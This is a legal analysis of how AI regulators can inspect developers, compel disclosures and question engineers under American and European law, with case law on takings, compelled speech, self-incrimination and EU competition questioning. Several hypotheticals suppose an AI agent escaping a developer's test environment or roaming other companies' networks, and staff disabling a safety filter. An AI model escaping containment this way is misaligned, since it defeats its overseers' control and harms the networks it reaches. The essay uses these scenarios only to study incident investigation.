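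Developers currently have the stronger argument, however. American laws on frontier AI mostly require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, so developers are less heavily regulated than Los Angeles hotels were. Most customers also use the models for ordinary work. A federal licensing law with detailed safety standards and scheduled inspections might bring AI within the exception, but it would still have to satisfy *Burger*, and a bare power to inspect any developer at any time would fail that test.

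Without the exception, a statute must provide what the *Patel* majority called precompliance review, a chance to put objections to a neutral decision-maker before suffering a penalty. This review can be quick and simple. The regulator could serve an order listing the systems it wants to examine and require the developer to preserve them unchanged in the meantime. The developer would then have a few days to object, and an administrative law judge, who hears cases within an agency, could rule on the objection. The developer would be fined only if it still refused after that ruling. If the regulator feared that someone would delete the logs, it could get a warrant without notifying the developer first, as in *Barlow's*. In an emergency, such as an AI agent still loose on other companies' networks, the Fourth Amendment allows officials to act without precompliance review or a warrant.

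Developers may say that even a few days' access to unreleased models exposes them to leaks and interrupts their work. To reduce the risk of leaks, a developer could ask the judge to let it keep the weights on its own servers and have inspectors run their tests there.

### Trade secrets as property

The Fifth Amendment also forbids the government to take private property for public use without paying for it. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984) the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property of this kind. Monsanto had to give the Environmental Protection Agency test data on its pesticides before selling them. Publishing the data could be a taking only if the statute guaranteed secrecy when Monsanto submitted it. Between 1972 and 1978 the statute did so, by barring the agency from publishing data that a company had marked as secret. Before 1972 the statute did not address the matter,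 and after 1978 it allowed the agency to publish health, safety and environmental data, so Monsanto had no reasonable expectation that data submitted in those periods would stay secret.

If a statute promises AI developers that their test results will stay secret and officials publish them after an accident, the government may therefore have to compensate the developers. A legislature could preserve the option to publish by providing from the start that the regulator may release safety information when the public interest requires it. *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* (Musser, 2026) describes the law on this as unsettled. Some scholars think a clear warning defeats the company's claim to compensation, while others object to making a company surrender property in return for a license.

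Musser reports that a court has struck down a whole statute for taking trade secrets only once. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled against a Massachusetts law that required tobacco companies to disclose their formulas. The two judges in the majority disagreed about the reason. One thought the law was automatically a taking because publishing a secret destroys its entire value. The other thought that automatic rule applied only to land, and used a looser test from *Penn Central* (1978). Under that test, a judge weighs the owner's economic loss, the owner's reasonable expectations and the character of the government's action.

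Drug companies lost a similar argument at the Ninth Circuit in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025). Oregon requires them to explain large price increases on expensive drugs. The state publishes the reports but withholds trade secrets unless the public interest requires disclosure. The industry's trade association argued that every such disclosure would be a taking. The court applied the *Penn Central* factors and rejected the claim, partly because a limited disclosure might leave a secret with much of its value. It also reasoned that governments have regulated medicines for over a century, and that a company could protect its secrets by not selling in Oregon.

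Both of those reasons are weaker for AI, because regulation of frontier models is only a few years old and a developer headquartered in San Francisco cannot easily leave California. A developer can cite the industry's short regulatory history both to insist on a warrant and to claim an expectation of secrecy, though each new statute makes those arguments harder to sustain.

The drug companies have asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. One of their questions is whether companies in "highly regulated" industries automatically lack a reasonable expectation that their secrets are safe (SCOTUSblog, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. O'Day*). The justices asked for the federal government's views in June 2026 (Moreno, 2026, *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law*).

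### xAI's trade-secret claim

AI developers have unusually strong reasons to fight over trade secrets, because other forms of intellectual property protect their work poorly. As Musser explains, copyright requires a human author and probably does not cover weights, while patents do not cover abstract ideas. Much of a developer's advantage also comes from better data and accumulated know-how. Publishing even general facts about how a company collects data can help attackers, who may plant misleading material online where the company is likely to collect it.

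xAI made the first major challenge of this kind. California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover at least twelve topics, including the sources or owners of the datasets, their approximate size, any copyrighted material and how the developer cleaned the data. xAI sued on December 29, 2025, three days before the law took effect, and published a brief summary the next day.

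On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block California's AI training data law while xAI's case continued, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). He accepted that xAI faced a credible threat of enforcement and that datasets could in principle be trade secrets. But xAI had described what AI companies do in general, without saying that its own datasets were unusual or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way, so he could not tell whether the law would expose a trade secret.

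The ruling leaves room for a better-prepared claim. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, points out that the law covers models released as far back as 2022, before any developer knew it would have to publish. That could help xAI show that the law upset its reasonable expectations. But OpenAI and Anthropic have posted fairly general summaries, and if California accepts those, xAI will struggle to show that compliance would reveal anything valuable.

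Confidential filing is the simplest answer to the trade-secret objection. A company loses its secret by telling people who are free to repeat it, so giving it to officials who must keep it confidential does much less harm. Redaction can protect secrets when the law requires publication, and California's law on frontier models, SB 53, allows it. But someone other than the company has to check the redactions, because companies may claim many trade secrets. By May 2020, drug companies had made 4,865 such claims in 1,112 reports filed in Oregon.

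A statute can also let companies claim compensation. The pesticide law in *Monsanto* sent disputes over the value of data to arbitration, and the Supreme Court accepted this. The Massachusetts tobacco law had no such procedure. Musser argues that courts are much less likely to strike down an entire law if companies can seek payment for a particular disclosure.

### Published statements and the First Amendment

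The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak as well as its power to silence them, and companies can rely on it. Judges ordinarily apply strict scrutiny to a law that compels a particular message, and few laws survive it. They usually apply a more lenient standard, intermediate scrutiny, to commercial speech, which traditionally means advertising and other speech that proposes a sale. Under that standard, the government has to show only a reasonable fit between the law and a substantial public interest.

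*Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985) set an even easier test. An Ohio lawyer had advertised to women injured by a contraceptive device, telling them that they would owe no legal fees if they lost but not that they might still owe court costs. The Supreme Court held that Ohio could require him to say so. A state may compel disclosure of "purely factual and uncontroversial" information about the terms of a service if the requirement is reasonably related to preventing deception and is not unduly burdensome.

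The Court limited that rule in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California required licensed pregnancy clinics, many of which opposed abortion, to post a notice that the state offered free or low-cost services, including abortion. The majority held that *Zauderer* did not apply because the notice described the state's services rather than the clinics' own, and because abortion is a controversial subject.

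*X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) extended the same concern to technology companies. California had required large social media companies to report whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. The Ninth Circuit applied strict scrutiny and found the requirement likely unconstitutional. The court reasoned that a company has to take a position on which controversial posts deserve moderation when it fits its policies into the state's categories.

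xAI's speech claim against AB 2013 came closer to succeeding than its property claim. It argued that the law forced it to speak and was partly an attempt to expose bias in AI models. Judge Bernal found no such aim in the statute. He treated the summaries as commercial speech because they help customers choose between products, and applied intermediate scrutiny. PPC Land reports that he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, since the evidence did not yet show whether California had demanded more than it needed. That was not enough to block the law.

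The dispute is partly about whether customers care about training data. xAI said that nobody could usefully compare models by reading about their datasets, a claim the judge thought strained credulity. Whitmer and Rashkovich (2026), in *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?*, compare the summaries to ingredient labels. They note that the public learned of child sexual abuse material in one widely used dataset only because outside researchers could look inside it. The example supports outside access to data more than it supports summaries, which would probably not have mentioned the material.

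xAI appealed, calling the ruling "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. The appeal judges seemed skeptical of the company at the hearing on November 18, as Atkins (2026), in *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law*, reported. They had not ruled by November 28, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

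### Reports to a regulator

A company that reports privately to a regulator does not have to deliver the government's message to its own customers. In *Stolfi* the Ninth Circuit stressed how common such reports are, from tax returns to notices of injuries caused by medical devices. Two other federal appeals courts had refused to treat such reports as compelled speech, one in a case about a tax form for large cash payments and the other in a case about investment managers' holdings. The Ninth Circuit preferred their approach, under which strict scrutiny applies only if a report forces the company to express a political or ideological view. It did not formally adopt it, because Oregon's law survived intermediate scrutiny anyway.

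Keeping a report confidential does not necessarily exempt it from First Amendment scrutiny. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the same court had applied strict scrutiny to a requirement that online businesses assess, in confidential reports, how their services might harm children. California had argued that the First Amendment did not apply because the public would never see the reports. The court disagreed because the businesses still had to give the state their opinions on a contested subject. The requirement also pushed them to restrict lawful content on the state's behalf.

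On November 9, 2026, the Ninth Circuit made a similar distinction in *Chamber of Commerce v. Sanchez*, a case about climate reports. California may require large companies to disclose emissions from their own operations and the energy they buy, because these are facts about the business. But it probably cannot make them disclose the emissions of independent suppliers and customers, or their own predictions of how climate change will affect their finances. The court considered those predictions subjective and potentially ideological, according to the National Law Review's *Ninth Circuit Limits California Climate Disclosure Laws* (2026). One judge dissented in part and would have blocked the emissions law entirely.

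An AI developer's test scores, computing use and incident dates resemble a company's own emissions. An estimate of how likely a model is to help someone build a biological weapon is closer to the climate predictions, and a report on what customers do with the model somewhat resembles a report on suppliers' emissions. A developer could therefore argue that a law requiring it to publish such a risk assessment deserves strict scrutiny.

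The regulator can reply that a safety assessment of the company's own product is a technical judgment and need not express a political view. *Stolfi* gives this some support, because Oregon could require drug companies to explain in their own words why they had raised prices. The regulator's argument is also stronger if it receives the assessment in confidence and asks about defined dangers, with the test results attached. A law that required developers to publish their views on whether their models were politically biased would be much harder to defend.

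Giving inspectors access to the model raises less of a speech problem, since they can run their own tests without making the company say anything. Mark and Scher also think that the First Amendment probably does not protect model weights, although it may protect the algorithms behind them.

Officials who want the public to see the facts can publish them under the government's own name. The Supreme Court suggested this in *Riley v. National Federation of the Blind* (1988), after striking down a law that made professional fundraisers tell donors how much of their money reached charities. The Court said the state could publish the fundraisers' financial reports without interrupting their requests for donations. An AI regulator could do the same with incident reports after removing genuine trade secrets. The statute should also keep the factual reports separate from the risk assessments, so that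 a court can strike down one requirement and leave the other in force.

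## Compelled testimony and private investigators in American law

A developer's logs may record that a dangerous test continued, but they seldom record why someone allowed it. An investigator has to question people to learn that, and people have a privilege against self-incrimination, which their company lacks. How much the privilege protects them depends partly on whether the investigator works for the government, a private body or their employer.

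### Claiming the privilege before an agency

A witness has to claim the privilege openly. In 2015 the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which supervises auditors of listed companies, ordered S. Brent Farhang, an audit manager, to produce documents and testify. He supplied some emails. The partner in charge of the audits then testified that he was "troubled" by signs that Farhang might have improperly altered audit papers. About a week later, Farhang's lawyer wrote that his client would "exercise his right to decline to appear."

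The Board censured Farhang, fined him $50,000 and barred him from working for any accounting firm registered with it. He appealed to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator that oversees the Board, and lost. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of the Application of S. Brent Farhang, CPA* (2018), he never claimed the privilege, even though the Board had sent him a form explaining that a valid claim would not count as refusing to cooperate.

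An engineer who receives a similar order from an AI regulator is therefore safer attending and claiming the privilege than staying away. The agency can then drop the question, ask a judge to reject her claim, or give her immunity and make her answer.

### Threats to jobs and public contracts

A government can pressure a witness without threatening jail. In the 1960s New Jersey investigators questioned police officers suspected of fixing traffic tickets. Under state law, officers who refused to answer could lose their jobs. They answered, and prosecutors used their answers to convict them. In *Garrity v. New Jersey* (1967) the Supreme Court reversed the convictions by six votes to three, calling the officers' choice "the antithesis of free choice to speak out or to remain silent." According to Levy's "Garrity v. New Jersey" (1986), the dissenters thought that a state could require police officers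 to help it detect crime.

The government can still require its employees to answer questions about their work. In 1968, the Supreme Court ruled for sanitation workers whom New York City had dismissed for refusing to give up the privilege. But it said the case would have been "entirely different" if the city had asked about their duties without requiring them to give it up. A government laboratory could therefore order one of its AI testers to explain a leak and dismiss her if she refused, provided that prosecutors could not use her answers against her.

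The same principle protects licenses and contracts. The Supreme Court held in *Spevack v. Klein* (1967) that a state cannot disbar a lawyer solely because he claims the privilege, and a licensed AI auditor could make the same argument. New York law once let officials cancel the public contracts of anyone who refused to testify about them or to waive immunity, and it barred that person from new contracts for five years. Several architects challenged the law, and the Supreme Court ruled for them in *Lefkowitz v. Turley* (1973).

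Companies do not share this protection. A painting company lost its public contracts under a similar New York law because its president refused to waive immunity. In 1968 the Supreme Court ruled that the company could not object, since it had no privilege of its own. So an independent researcher who tests models for the government in her own name has the same protection as the architects, but a developer could lose a government contract because its chief executive refused to testify.

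### How an agency grants immunity

Title 18 of the U.S. Code sets out how to give a witness the immunity that the Supreme Court approved in *Kastigar*. This immunity covers both her answers and the evidence they lead to. Section 6002 defines the immunity. Section 6003 applies to courts and grand juries, section 6004 to federal agencies and section 6005 to Congress.

The Federal Trade Commission can order a witness to testify despite her claim of the privilege against self-incrimination, without a judge's approval. Under its rule, which CustomsMobile reprints, the Commission must first conclude that her testimony may be necessary to the public interest and that she has refused, or is likely to refuse, to testify because of the privilege. It must then get approval from the attorney general or a delegate.

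Prosecutors who want to compel a witness to testify in court need a judge's order and a senior official's approval. The Justice Department's *Witness Immunity* lists the officials who can give this approval, from the attorney general down to designated deputy assistant attorneys general. Congress has to notify the attorney general but does not need approval.

An agency can use this procedure only if it already has the power to issue subpoenas and take sworn testimony, according to IRS guidance. Congress would have to give a new AI office both powers. After an incident, the office would also need the Justice Department's cooperation, which the department could refuse while deciding whom to prosecute.

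A witness who refuses to answer despite having immunity can go to jail. In *Kastigar v. United States*, which reached the Supreme Court, a judge had ordered the witnesses into custody until they answered or the grand jury's term ended.

State regulators cannot use the federal statute, but many states have their own immunity laws. Under *Murphy v. Waterfront Commission* (1964), federal prosecutors cannot use testimony that a state compelled under these laws, or evidence derived from it. California could therefore complicate a federal prosecution by compelling an engineer to testify about an AI incident, and it would not need federal approval to do so.

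### What prosecutors must prove afterwards

If prosecutors later charge the witness, they must meet the *Kastigar* burden of proof for the evidence they gave the grand jury as well as the evidence they use at trial. They have to show that the evidence more likely than not came from a source independent of the compelled testimony.

Courts disagree about whether the rule also limits how compelled testimony may influence prosecutors' decisions. In 1973 the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the Midwest, suggested that the rule might bar prosecutors from using such testimony even to focus an investigation or plan cross-examination. The Second Circuit is more lenient. If the testimony might have influenced a decision, its judges ask whether prosecutors would have taken the same step anyway. Suppose an engineer's immunized account makes one of three managers look trustworthy, and prosecutors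 then recruit that manager as a witness against the engineer. In the Second Circuit, they would need to show that they would have approached him without her account.

The best-known failure to meet this burden followed the Iran-Contra affair, in which American officials secretly sold weapons to Iran and passed some of the proceeds to rebels in Nicaragua. Oliver North, a former White House aide, testified to Congress under immunity on live television in July 1987. The prosecutors had sealed evidence beforehand and tried to avoid the broadcasts, but many of their witnesses had watched them. A jury convicted North on three counts. In *United States v. North* (1990), the D.C. Circuit set the convictions aside because the trial judge had not checked whether the witnesses had drawn on North's testimony. The court required a review witness by witness and, if necessary, line by line. The prosecutor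 dropped the case in 1991, after an important witness said that North's testimony had influenced his own.

Testimony compelled abroad can cause the same problem. Anthony Allen and Anthony Conti had worked in London for the Dutch bank Rabobank, where they helped prepare its figures for LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate that banks around the world used to price loans. In 2013 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) questioned them about manipulation of the rate. They faced prison if they refused to answer, and British law gave them only direct-use immunity.

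The FCA then opened a case against a colleague, Paul Robson, and, following its normal procedure, sent him the evidence, including transcripts of both interviews. Robson annotated the transcripts and took several pages of notes. The FCA soon dropped its case, and the U.S. Justice Department took it up. Robson pleaded guilty and became an important witness against Allen and Conti. He was the only source for some of the evidence the grand jury heard. A New York jury convicted both men in 2015, and the judge sentenced Allen to two years in prison and Conti to a year and a day.

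In *United States v. Allen* (2017), the Second Circuit reversed the convictions and dismissed the charges. The court held that the Fifth Amendment bars American prosecutors from using compelled testimony even if a foreign government obtained it lawfully. Robson had changed his account after studying transcripts of the compelled testimony, and his general assurance that they had not influenced him was not enough. The Justice Department had argued that the FCA was like a private employer, which can threaten to dismiss a worker for staying silent. The court replied that only a government can force a person to choose between incriminating herself, lying under oath and being punished for silence. In addition, neither defendant worked for the bank when the FCA questioned him.

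The Second Circuit declined to reconsider the decision, according to the National Law Review's *Second Circuit Will Not Revisit Opinion Barring Testimony Compelled by Foreign Sovereigns*. The decision does not bind federal courts in California, where the law is less certain. The Ninth Circuit once applied the same constitutional rule to a statement taken by foreign police, but it later questioned that ruling in passing.

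An AI incident could easily produce the same difficulty, because one model may cause harm in several countries and the people who built it may work in more than one. If a British regulator compelled an engineer in London to explain what went wrong, American prosecutors would need to avoid her transcript and check who else had read it.

In both *North* and *Allen*, the problem was that witnesses had been exposed to the defendant's compelled testimony. After an AI incident, an engineer's colleagues would usually be the people best able to testify against her, and they would want to know what she had said. Prosecutors could reduce the risk by recording her colleagues' accounts before she testifies. The regulator could also restrict her transcript to a small team and leave her compelled answers out of any public report.

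### The price of silence

A witness's silence may count against her in a civil case even if she successfully claims the privilege. Officials at a Rhode Island prison accused Nicholas Palmigiano of inciting a disturbance and told him that he could stay silent at his disciplinary hearing, but that they could hold his silence against him. In *Baxter v. Palmigiano* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed this. It held that the Fifth Amendment does not forbid an adverse inference in a civil case, meaning a conclusion that someone refused to answer because the truth would have hurt her, as long as there is also other evidence against her.

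Suppose a company sues an engineer after an AI agent breaks into its network, and she refuses to say whether she switched off a safety filter. If logs show that someone used her account to switch it off, the jury may infer from her refusal that she did it. But the jury may not draw that inference from her silence alone if the company has no evidence about the filter.

An employee's silence can hurt her employer too. New York City sued the security company Brink's because its workers had stolen coins from parking meters. Several of the workers claimed the privilege, and in *Brink's Inc. v. City of New York* (1983) the Second Circuit allowed the jury to draw an inference against the company. A developer could face the same inference if its engineers refuse to testify.

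A developer can usually dismiss an engineer who refuses to talk to its lawyers, unless a contract or a whistleblower law protects her. *Garrity* restrains only the government, and most private employers in America can dismiss staff for almost any reason. Before an interview, the lawyers will normally warn her that they represent only the company, which can pass her answers to the government. Prosecutors can then use those answers against her, because the law does not treat them as compelled.

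### When a private investigator counts as the state

*Garrity* does apply if the private questioner is really acting for the government. Several federal appeals courts have held that its immunity arises automatically when an employee answers under threat of dismissal. Prosecutors could discover years later that a company's lawyers had in effect given a suspect immunity without any official's approval.

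The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices American stockbrokers, has mostly avoided this problem. In 2000 its predecessor, the NASD, and federal prosecutors were both investigating trades by a brokerage called D.L. Cromwell. The NASD demanded interviews with several of the brokerage's employees under a rule that let it punish anyone who refused. The employees sued, arguing that the NASD was the prosecutors' "willing tool".

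The brokerage's staff had some grounds to suspect that the NASD was acting for prosecutors. It had exchanged documents with the FBI, and an FBI agent had told one of them that the two organizations were working together. The NASD also had a three-person unit whose only job was to help prosecutors. But the Second Circuit ruled against the staff in *D.L. Cromwell Investments, Inc. v. NASD Regulation, Inc.* (2002). It reasoned that the NASD was a private corporation without government money or appointees, and that close regulation does not make a private body part of the state. More importantly, the NASD's enforcement staff had decided on the interviews themselves, for their own investigation. The court accepted that the special unit might well count as part of the state when it helped prosecutors, but found that the NASD had kept it sufficiently separate from the enforcement staff.

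A broker can still try to prove that a private regulator acted jointly with the government. In 2006, according to the law firm Proskauer, the SEC told the NASD to reconsider its permanent ban on a broker who had claimed the privilege, because the NASD had denied him evidence that might have shown such joint action. Earlier that year the SEC had set aside a similar ban on the banker Frank Quattrone without deciding whether the NASD's conduct counted as government action.

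FINRA's private status has also survived a broader challenge. The brokerage Alpine Securities argued that a private body could not lawfully exercise so much power over the industry. In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit blocked FINRA from expelling the firm before the SEC had reviewed the case, but did not decide the larger questions, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024). The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, according to Venable's *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority* (2025). In April 2026 Judge Beryl Howell rejected most of the firm's remaining claims, holding that FINRA is private and subordinate to the SEC, according to AltsWire's *Court Dismisses Alpine's Constitutional Challenge to FINRA Authority*.

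The PCAOB does similar work, and Congress modeled it on the securities industry's self-regulators. But Congress created it by statute, and the SEC appoints its five members. In the Supreme Court case *Free Enterprise Fund v. Public Company Accounting Oversight Bd* (2010), both sides agreed that it was "part of the Government" for constitutional purposes. An accountant can therefore validly claim the privilege before the PCAOB without being punished for it, while a broker who claims it before FINRA risks losing her career.

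### Deutsche Bank's internal investigation

A company's own lawyers can count as state actors. In April 2010 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates derivatives, asked Deutsche Bank to "voluntarily" have outside lawyers review its LIBOR submissions and report on their progress. The bank hired the law firm Paul Weiss, which held nearly 200 interviews with more than fifty employees over almost five years and shared the results with the government.

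One of those employees was Gavin Black, a trader. Officials had told Paul Weiss to interview a group of employees that included him, and in 2014 the firm asked the government's permission before questioning him again. Officials also told one of the firm's lawyers to interview another employee "as if he were a prosecutor." The partner in charge later testified that employees could either cooperate or find a new job. The government itself did not interview anyone at the bank until late 2013.

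After a jury convicted Black, he argued that the government had compelled his statements. In *United States v. Connolly* (2019), Judge Colleen McMahon of the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York agreed that the bank's interviews were "fairly attributable" to the government. The bank could hardly have refused the request, because it could have lost important licenses if convicted of a crime. She distinguished *Cromwell* because the NASD had asked its own questions in its own investigation. In Black's case, she concluded, the government had relied on the bank to investigate for it.

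Prosecutors had argued that such a ruling would make it harder for companies to cooperate with them. Judge McMahon accepted that outsourcing an investigation saves public money but did not think the savings could outweigh a defendant's constitutional right. She still refused to overturn the conviction because the prosecutors had not used Black's statements against him. The Second Circuit reversed the conviction in 2022 because the evidence did not prove fraud.

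Because Black lost his motion, other judges may treat the finding about Deutsche Bank as a nonbinding remark, according to WilmerHale's *Connolly Ruling Creates Complications for Prosecutors, Companies Seeking to Cooperate* (2019). Faegre Drinker (2020), another law firm, noted that very few courts had cited the case by July 2020 and that a federal court in Illinois had rejected an argument based on it. Aganga-Williams and Nabutovsky (2024), in *'Outsourcing' Ruling, 5 Years On*, describe the decision as a warning rather than a turning point. That seems right, partly because the facts were extreme and the government chose not to offer evidence that it had done its own investigation of the bank.

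The Second Circuit had already shown how a company can avoid this result. While New York's attorney general was investigating the insurance broker Marsh & McLennan, the company demanded interviews with two executives and dismissed them when they refused. In *Gilman v. Marsh & McLennan* (2016), the court treated the demand as the company's own because nothing showed that the attorney general had forced or steered it.

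### Auditors and licensed assessors of AI developers

These rulings suggest how a court would decide whether a private auditor at an AI developer counts as part of the state. If the government created the auditing body and appoints its leaders, as with the PCAOB, it probably does. Otherwise the court would look at who decided to question the engineer, who threatened her with dismissal, and whether officials were running their own investigation.

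Suppose a state law requires a developer to hire an auditor every year. The developer chooses and pays the firm, and the firm decides which engineers to interview. Because the state has required an audit but not any particular interview, a court would probably treat the auditor as private. An engineer who refused to talk could then lose her job, and if she did talk, prosecutors could use her answers.

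The result could change if, after an incident, the state attorney general gave the auditor the names of three engineers, suggested questions and asked for summaries of their answers, while his own staff interviewed no one. If the developer also threatened to dismiss anyone who refused to answer, the case would look much like *Connolly*. The attorney general could avoid this by sending his own investigators and leaving the auditor to its ordinary work.

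An engineer's claim to the privilege also depends on how the audit law is worded. Accounting firms registered with the PCAOB must require their staff to agree to cooperate with the board as a condition of keeping their jobs. If an AI law required developers to dismiss employees who refused to talk to a private auditor, the threat of dismissal would come from the legislature, and an engineer would have a much stronger claim under *Garrity*. If the law fined her directly for refusing, the state would plainly be compelling her, and she could claim the privilege even if the auditor was private.

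It is less clear whether an assessor licensed by the government counts as private. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would have the government license private assessors called independent verification organizations. A license alone is unlikely to make an assessor part of the state, because the NASD was registered with the SEC and still counted as private. The court in *Cromwell* also asked whether a private body was using powers that traditionally belong only to the state. Testing AI models is not such a power, since private groups did it before any law required it.

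An engineer could rely instead on the longer list of tests in *Connolly*, which includes whether the government has delegated a public function or taken part in a joint activity. Her argument would be stronger if officials assigned an assessor to each developer, told the assessor whom to interview, or used the assessor's interviews in place of their own. The developer might have a separate objection if the assessor could order a model off the market. *Alpine* suggests that a court might block such an order until a government agency had reviewed it.

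Congress could avoid much of this uncertainty by stating in the law whether employees may refuse to answer an assessor's questions and whether prosecutors may use any answers they give.

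## The right to silence in European law, 1989 to 2022

European law also treats companies and individuals differently, but less sharply than American law does. Companies have a limited privilege against self-incrimination, and individuals can sometimes invoke theirs against administrative fines as well as criminal charges. Two courts developed these rules. The Court of Justice of the European Union, in Luxembourg, interprets EU law, and its early cases on silence concerned companies suspected of breaking competition rules. The European Court of Human Rights, in Strasbourg, applies the European Convention on Human Rights, and its main cases on silence concerned individuals.

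### Questions that a company must answer

The European Commission enforces EU competition law and can order companies to supply information. In the 1980s it sent a questionnaire to Orkem, a chemical company that it suspected of fixing prices. Orkem objected that the Commission was forcing it to confess.

In *Orkem v Commission* (1989), the Court of Justice held that companies have no general right to withhold evidence against themselves. A company under investigation must state the facts it knows and hand over its documents, even if they help to prove the case against it. But the Commission has to prove the infringement, so it cannot demand an answer that might amount to admitting it. It could not, for example, ask Orkem for details of "every step or concerted measure" taken to support the suspected price initiatives.

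On the same day and for the same reasons, the Court of Justice (1989) annulled some of the Commission's questions to another chemical company, Solvay. It also held that the Commission may keep asking for information after it has proof of an infringement, for instance to find out how long the infringement lasted or who else took part.

A later case about steel tubes shows how judges apply the rule to particular questions. In August 1997 the Commission asked the German producer Mannesmannröhren-Werke about meetings of two groups, the "Europe-Japan Club" and the "Special Circle". It requested the dates, places and participants of meetings since 1984, along with travel records, invitations and minutes. If the company could not find the documents for a meeting, it had to describe the meeting's purpose and what the participants had decided. The Commission also asked how those decisions related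 to four agreements from 1962. The company refused to answer.

In *Mannesmannröhren-Werke AG v Commission of the European Communities* (2001), the Court of First Instance, the EU's lower court, decided which of the Commission's questions the company had to answer. The company had to supply the dates of the meetings, the names of the participants and existing documents. It did not have to describe the purpose of the meetings or the decisions made at them, because the Commission clearly suspected that the participants had met to fix prices. It also did not have to explain the link with the 1962 agreements, because that would have meant giving its own assessment of decisions that the Commission thought illegal.

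The court did not think the factual questions were unfair, because the company could argue later that the facts had an innocent meaning. That reasoning is fair when the facts are ambiguous, but the chance to argue later gives little protection to a company whose answer has only one plausible meaning.

The Court of Justice kept to the *Orkem* rule in *Commission v SGL Carbon* (2006). Later rulings added some details, which the European Court of Human Rights summarizes in *De Legé v. the Netherlands* (2022). A company that voluntarily answers an improper question cannot later claim that the Commission made it incriminate itself, so it should object before replying. In *Qualcomm v Commission* (2021), the Court of Justice added that a company cannot refuse a request merely because the document does not exist yet. To refuse, it has to show that its answer might admit an infringement. An AI developer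 would therefore probably have to extract figures from its logs and put them in a new table if the Commission asked.

Facts can still be hard to distinguish from admissions. In an investigation of the cement industry, the Commission asked the producer Buzzi Unicem to comment on its profit margins. Pereira de Sousa, a law lecturer in Porto, considers this equivalent to asking for an admission. The EU's lower court allowed the question, again because the company could offer another interpretation later. An adviser to the Court of Justice thought this was wrong, but the Court did not settle the point.

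### Four questions to an AI developer

The Commission has had powers to investigate the developers of general-purpose AI models since August 2026, under the EU's AI Act, and the *Orkem* rule is the natural starting point for deciding which questions they must answer. Suppose that an AI agent escaped from a developer's test environment, and the Commission suspects that the developer illegally failed to report it. It might ask four questions:

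- *When did the agent first reach a computer outside the test environment, and which employees received an alert?* The developer must answer, because these are facts, like the dates and names in the steel-tube case. It makes no difference that the date may prove that the company should have filed a report.
- *Please provide the test logs, the minutes of the safety committee and staff messages about the escape.* The developer must hand these over because they already exist. It could argue that the request covers more than the Commission needs, but not that the documents incriminate it.
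- *Why did the safety committee meet on July 12, and what did it decide about reporting the escape?* The developer can refuse if the Commission suspects that the committee decided to hide the incident. It must still produce the minutes, which may contain the same information.
- *How well did your safeguards work that night?* This one is uncertain. If the Commission also suspects that the safeguards were illegally weak, a frank answer might admit an infringement. If it is investigating only the missing report, the developer has a much weaker reason to refuse.

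So a company's right to refuse to answer depends on both what the Commission suspects and how it words the question. A developer's lawyers would want to know which infringement the Commission is investigating before they approve any answers.

### Individuals and their documents

Four years after *Orkem*, the European Court of Human Rights gave individuals much stronger protection. French customs officers suspected a man named Funke of breaking rules on foreign currency and demanded his foreign bank statements. They believed the statements existed but were not certain, and he faced financial penalties for refusing to produce them. In *Funke v. France* (1993), the Court held that this violated his right to a fair trial. The officers had been unable or unwilling to get the evidence another way, and the special needs of customs law did not justify making him supply it.

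*Saunders v. the United Kingdom* (1996) concerned spoken answers. Government inspectors had questioned Ernest Saunders, a former chief executive of the brewer Guinness, about a takeover, under a law that penalized refusing to answer. Prosecutors later used the transcripts to help convict him. The Court held that this made his trial unfair, even though some of his answers did not directly incriminate him. Britain later changed its statutes to restrict such use of compelled answers.

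The same judgment held that the privilege does not cover material that exists independently of the suspect's will. This test clearly separates a compelled interview from a police search, but it is less clear how it applies to an order like the one in *Funke*. The bank had already written the statements, but the customs officers wanted Funke to find them and hand them over.

Two Swiss tax cases added to the uncertainty. In *J.B. v. Switzerland* (2001), tax officials learned that a man had undeclared investments and fined him for not handing over all the documents about the companies he had invested in. In *Chambaz v. Switzerland* (2012), officials fined a man for refusing to produce all the papers about his dealings with a company and its banks, then opened an investigation into him for tax evasion while he was appealing. The Court found a violation in both cases because neither man could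 rule out that the papers would expose him to a charge of tax evasion. In *Chambaz*, it did not discuss the distinction it had drawn in *Saunders*.

The Court reconciled these cases in *De Legé*. The Dutch tax authorities had received data stolen from a Luxembourg bank and found by Belgian investigators during a criminal case. The data identified Levinus de Legé as an account holder. He refused to supply details, and a judge ordered him to produce his bank statements or pay €5,000 for each day of delay, up to €50,000. He complied, and the tax authorities used the statements to recalculate a fine of less than €1,000. This lowered the fine, because they had overestimated his balance.

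De Legé argued that he had been forced to provide evidence against himself. The Dutch Supreme Court had replied that handing over any document confirms that it exists, so accepting his argument would eliminate the *Saunders* distinction. The European Court of Human Rights also ruled against him, but on narrower grounds. Authorities may compel a suspect to produce documents if they ask for specific, relevant ones that they know already exist. They may not go on a "fishing expedition" for documents that they merely believe exist, because a suspect who produces those tells them something new, much as a witness does.

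Escobar Veas (2023), in *De Legé v. the Netherlands*, likens the European Court's reasoning to that of the U.S. Supreme Court in *Fisher* and *Hubbell*, which also asked what the government already knew. Awkwardly, this reasoning gives more protection to a suspect who has hidden her papers well than to one whose papers investigators have already traced.

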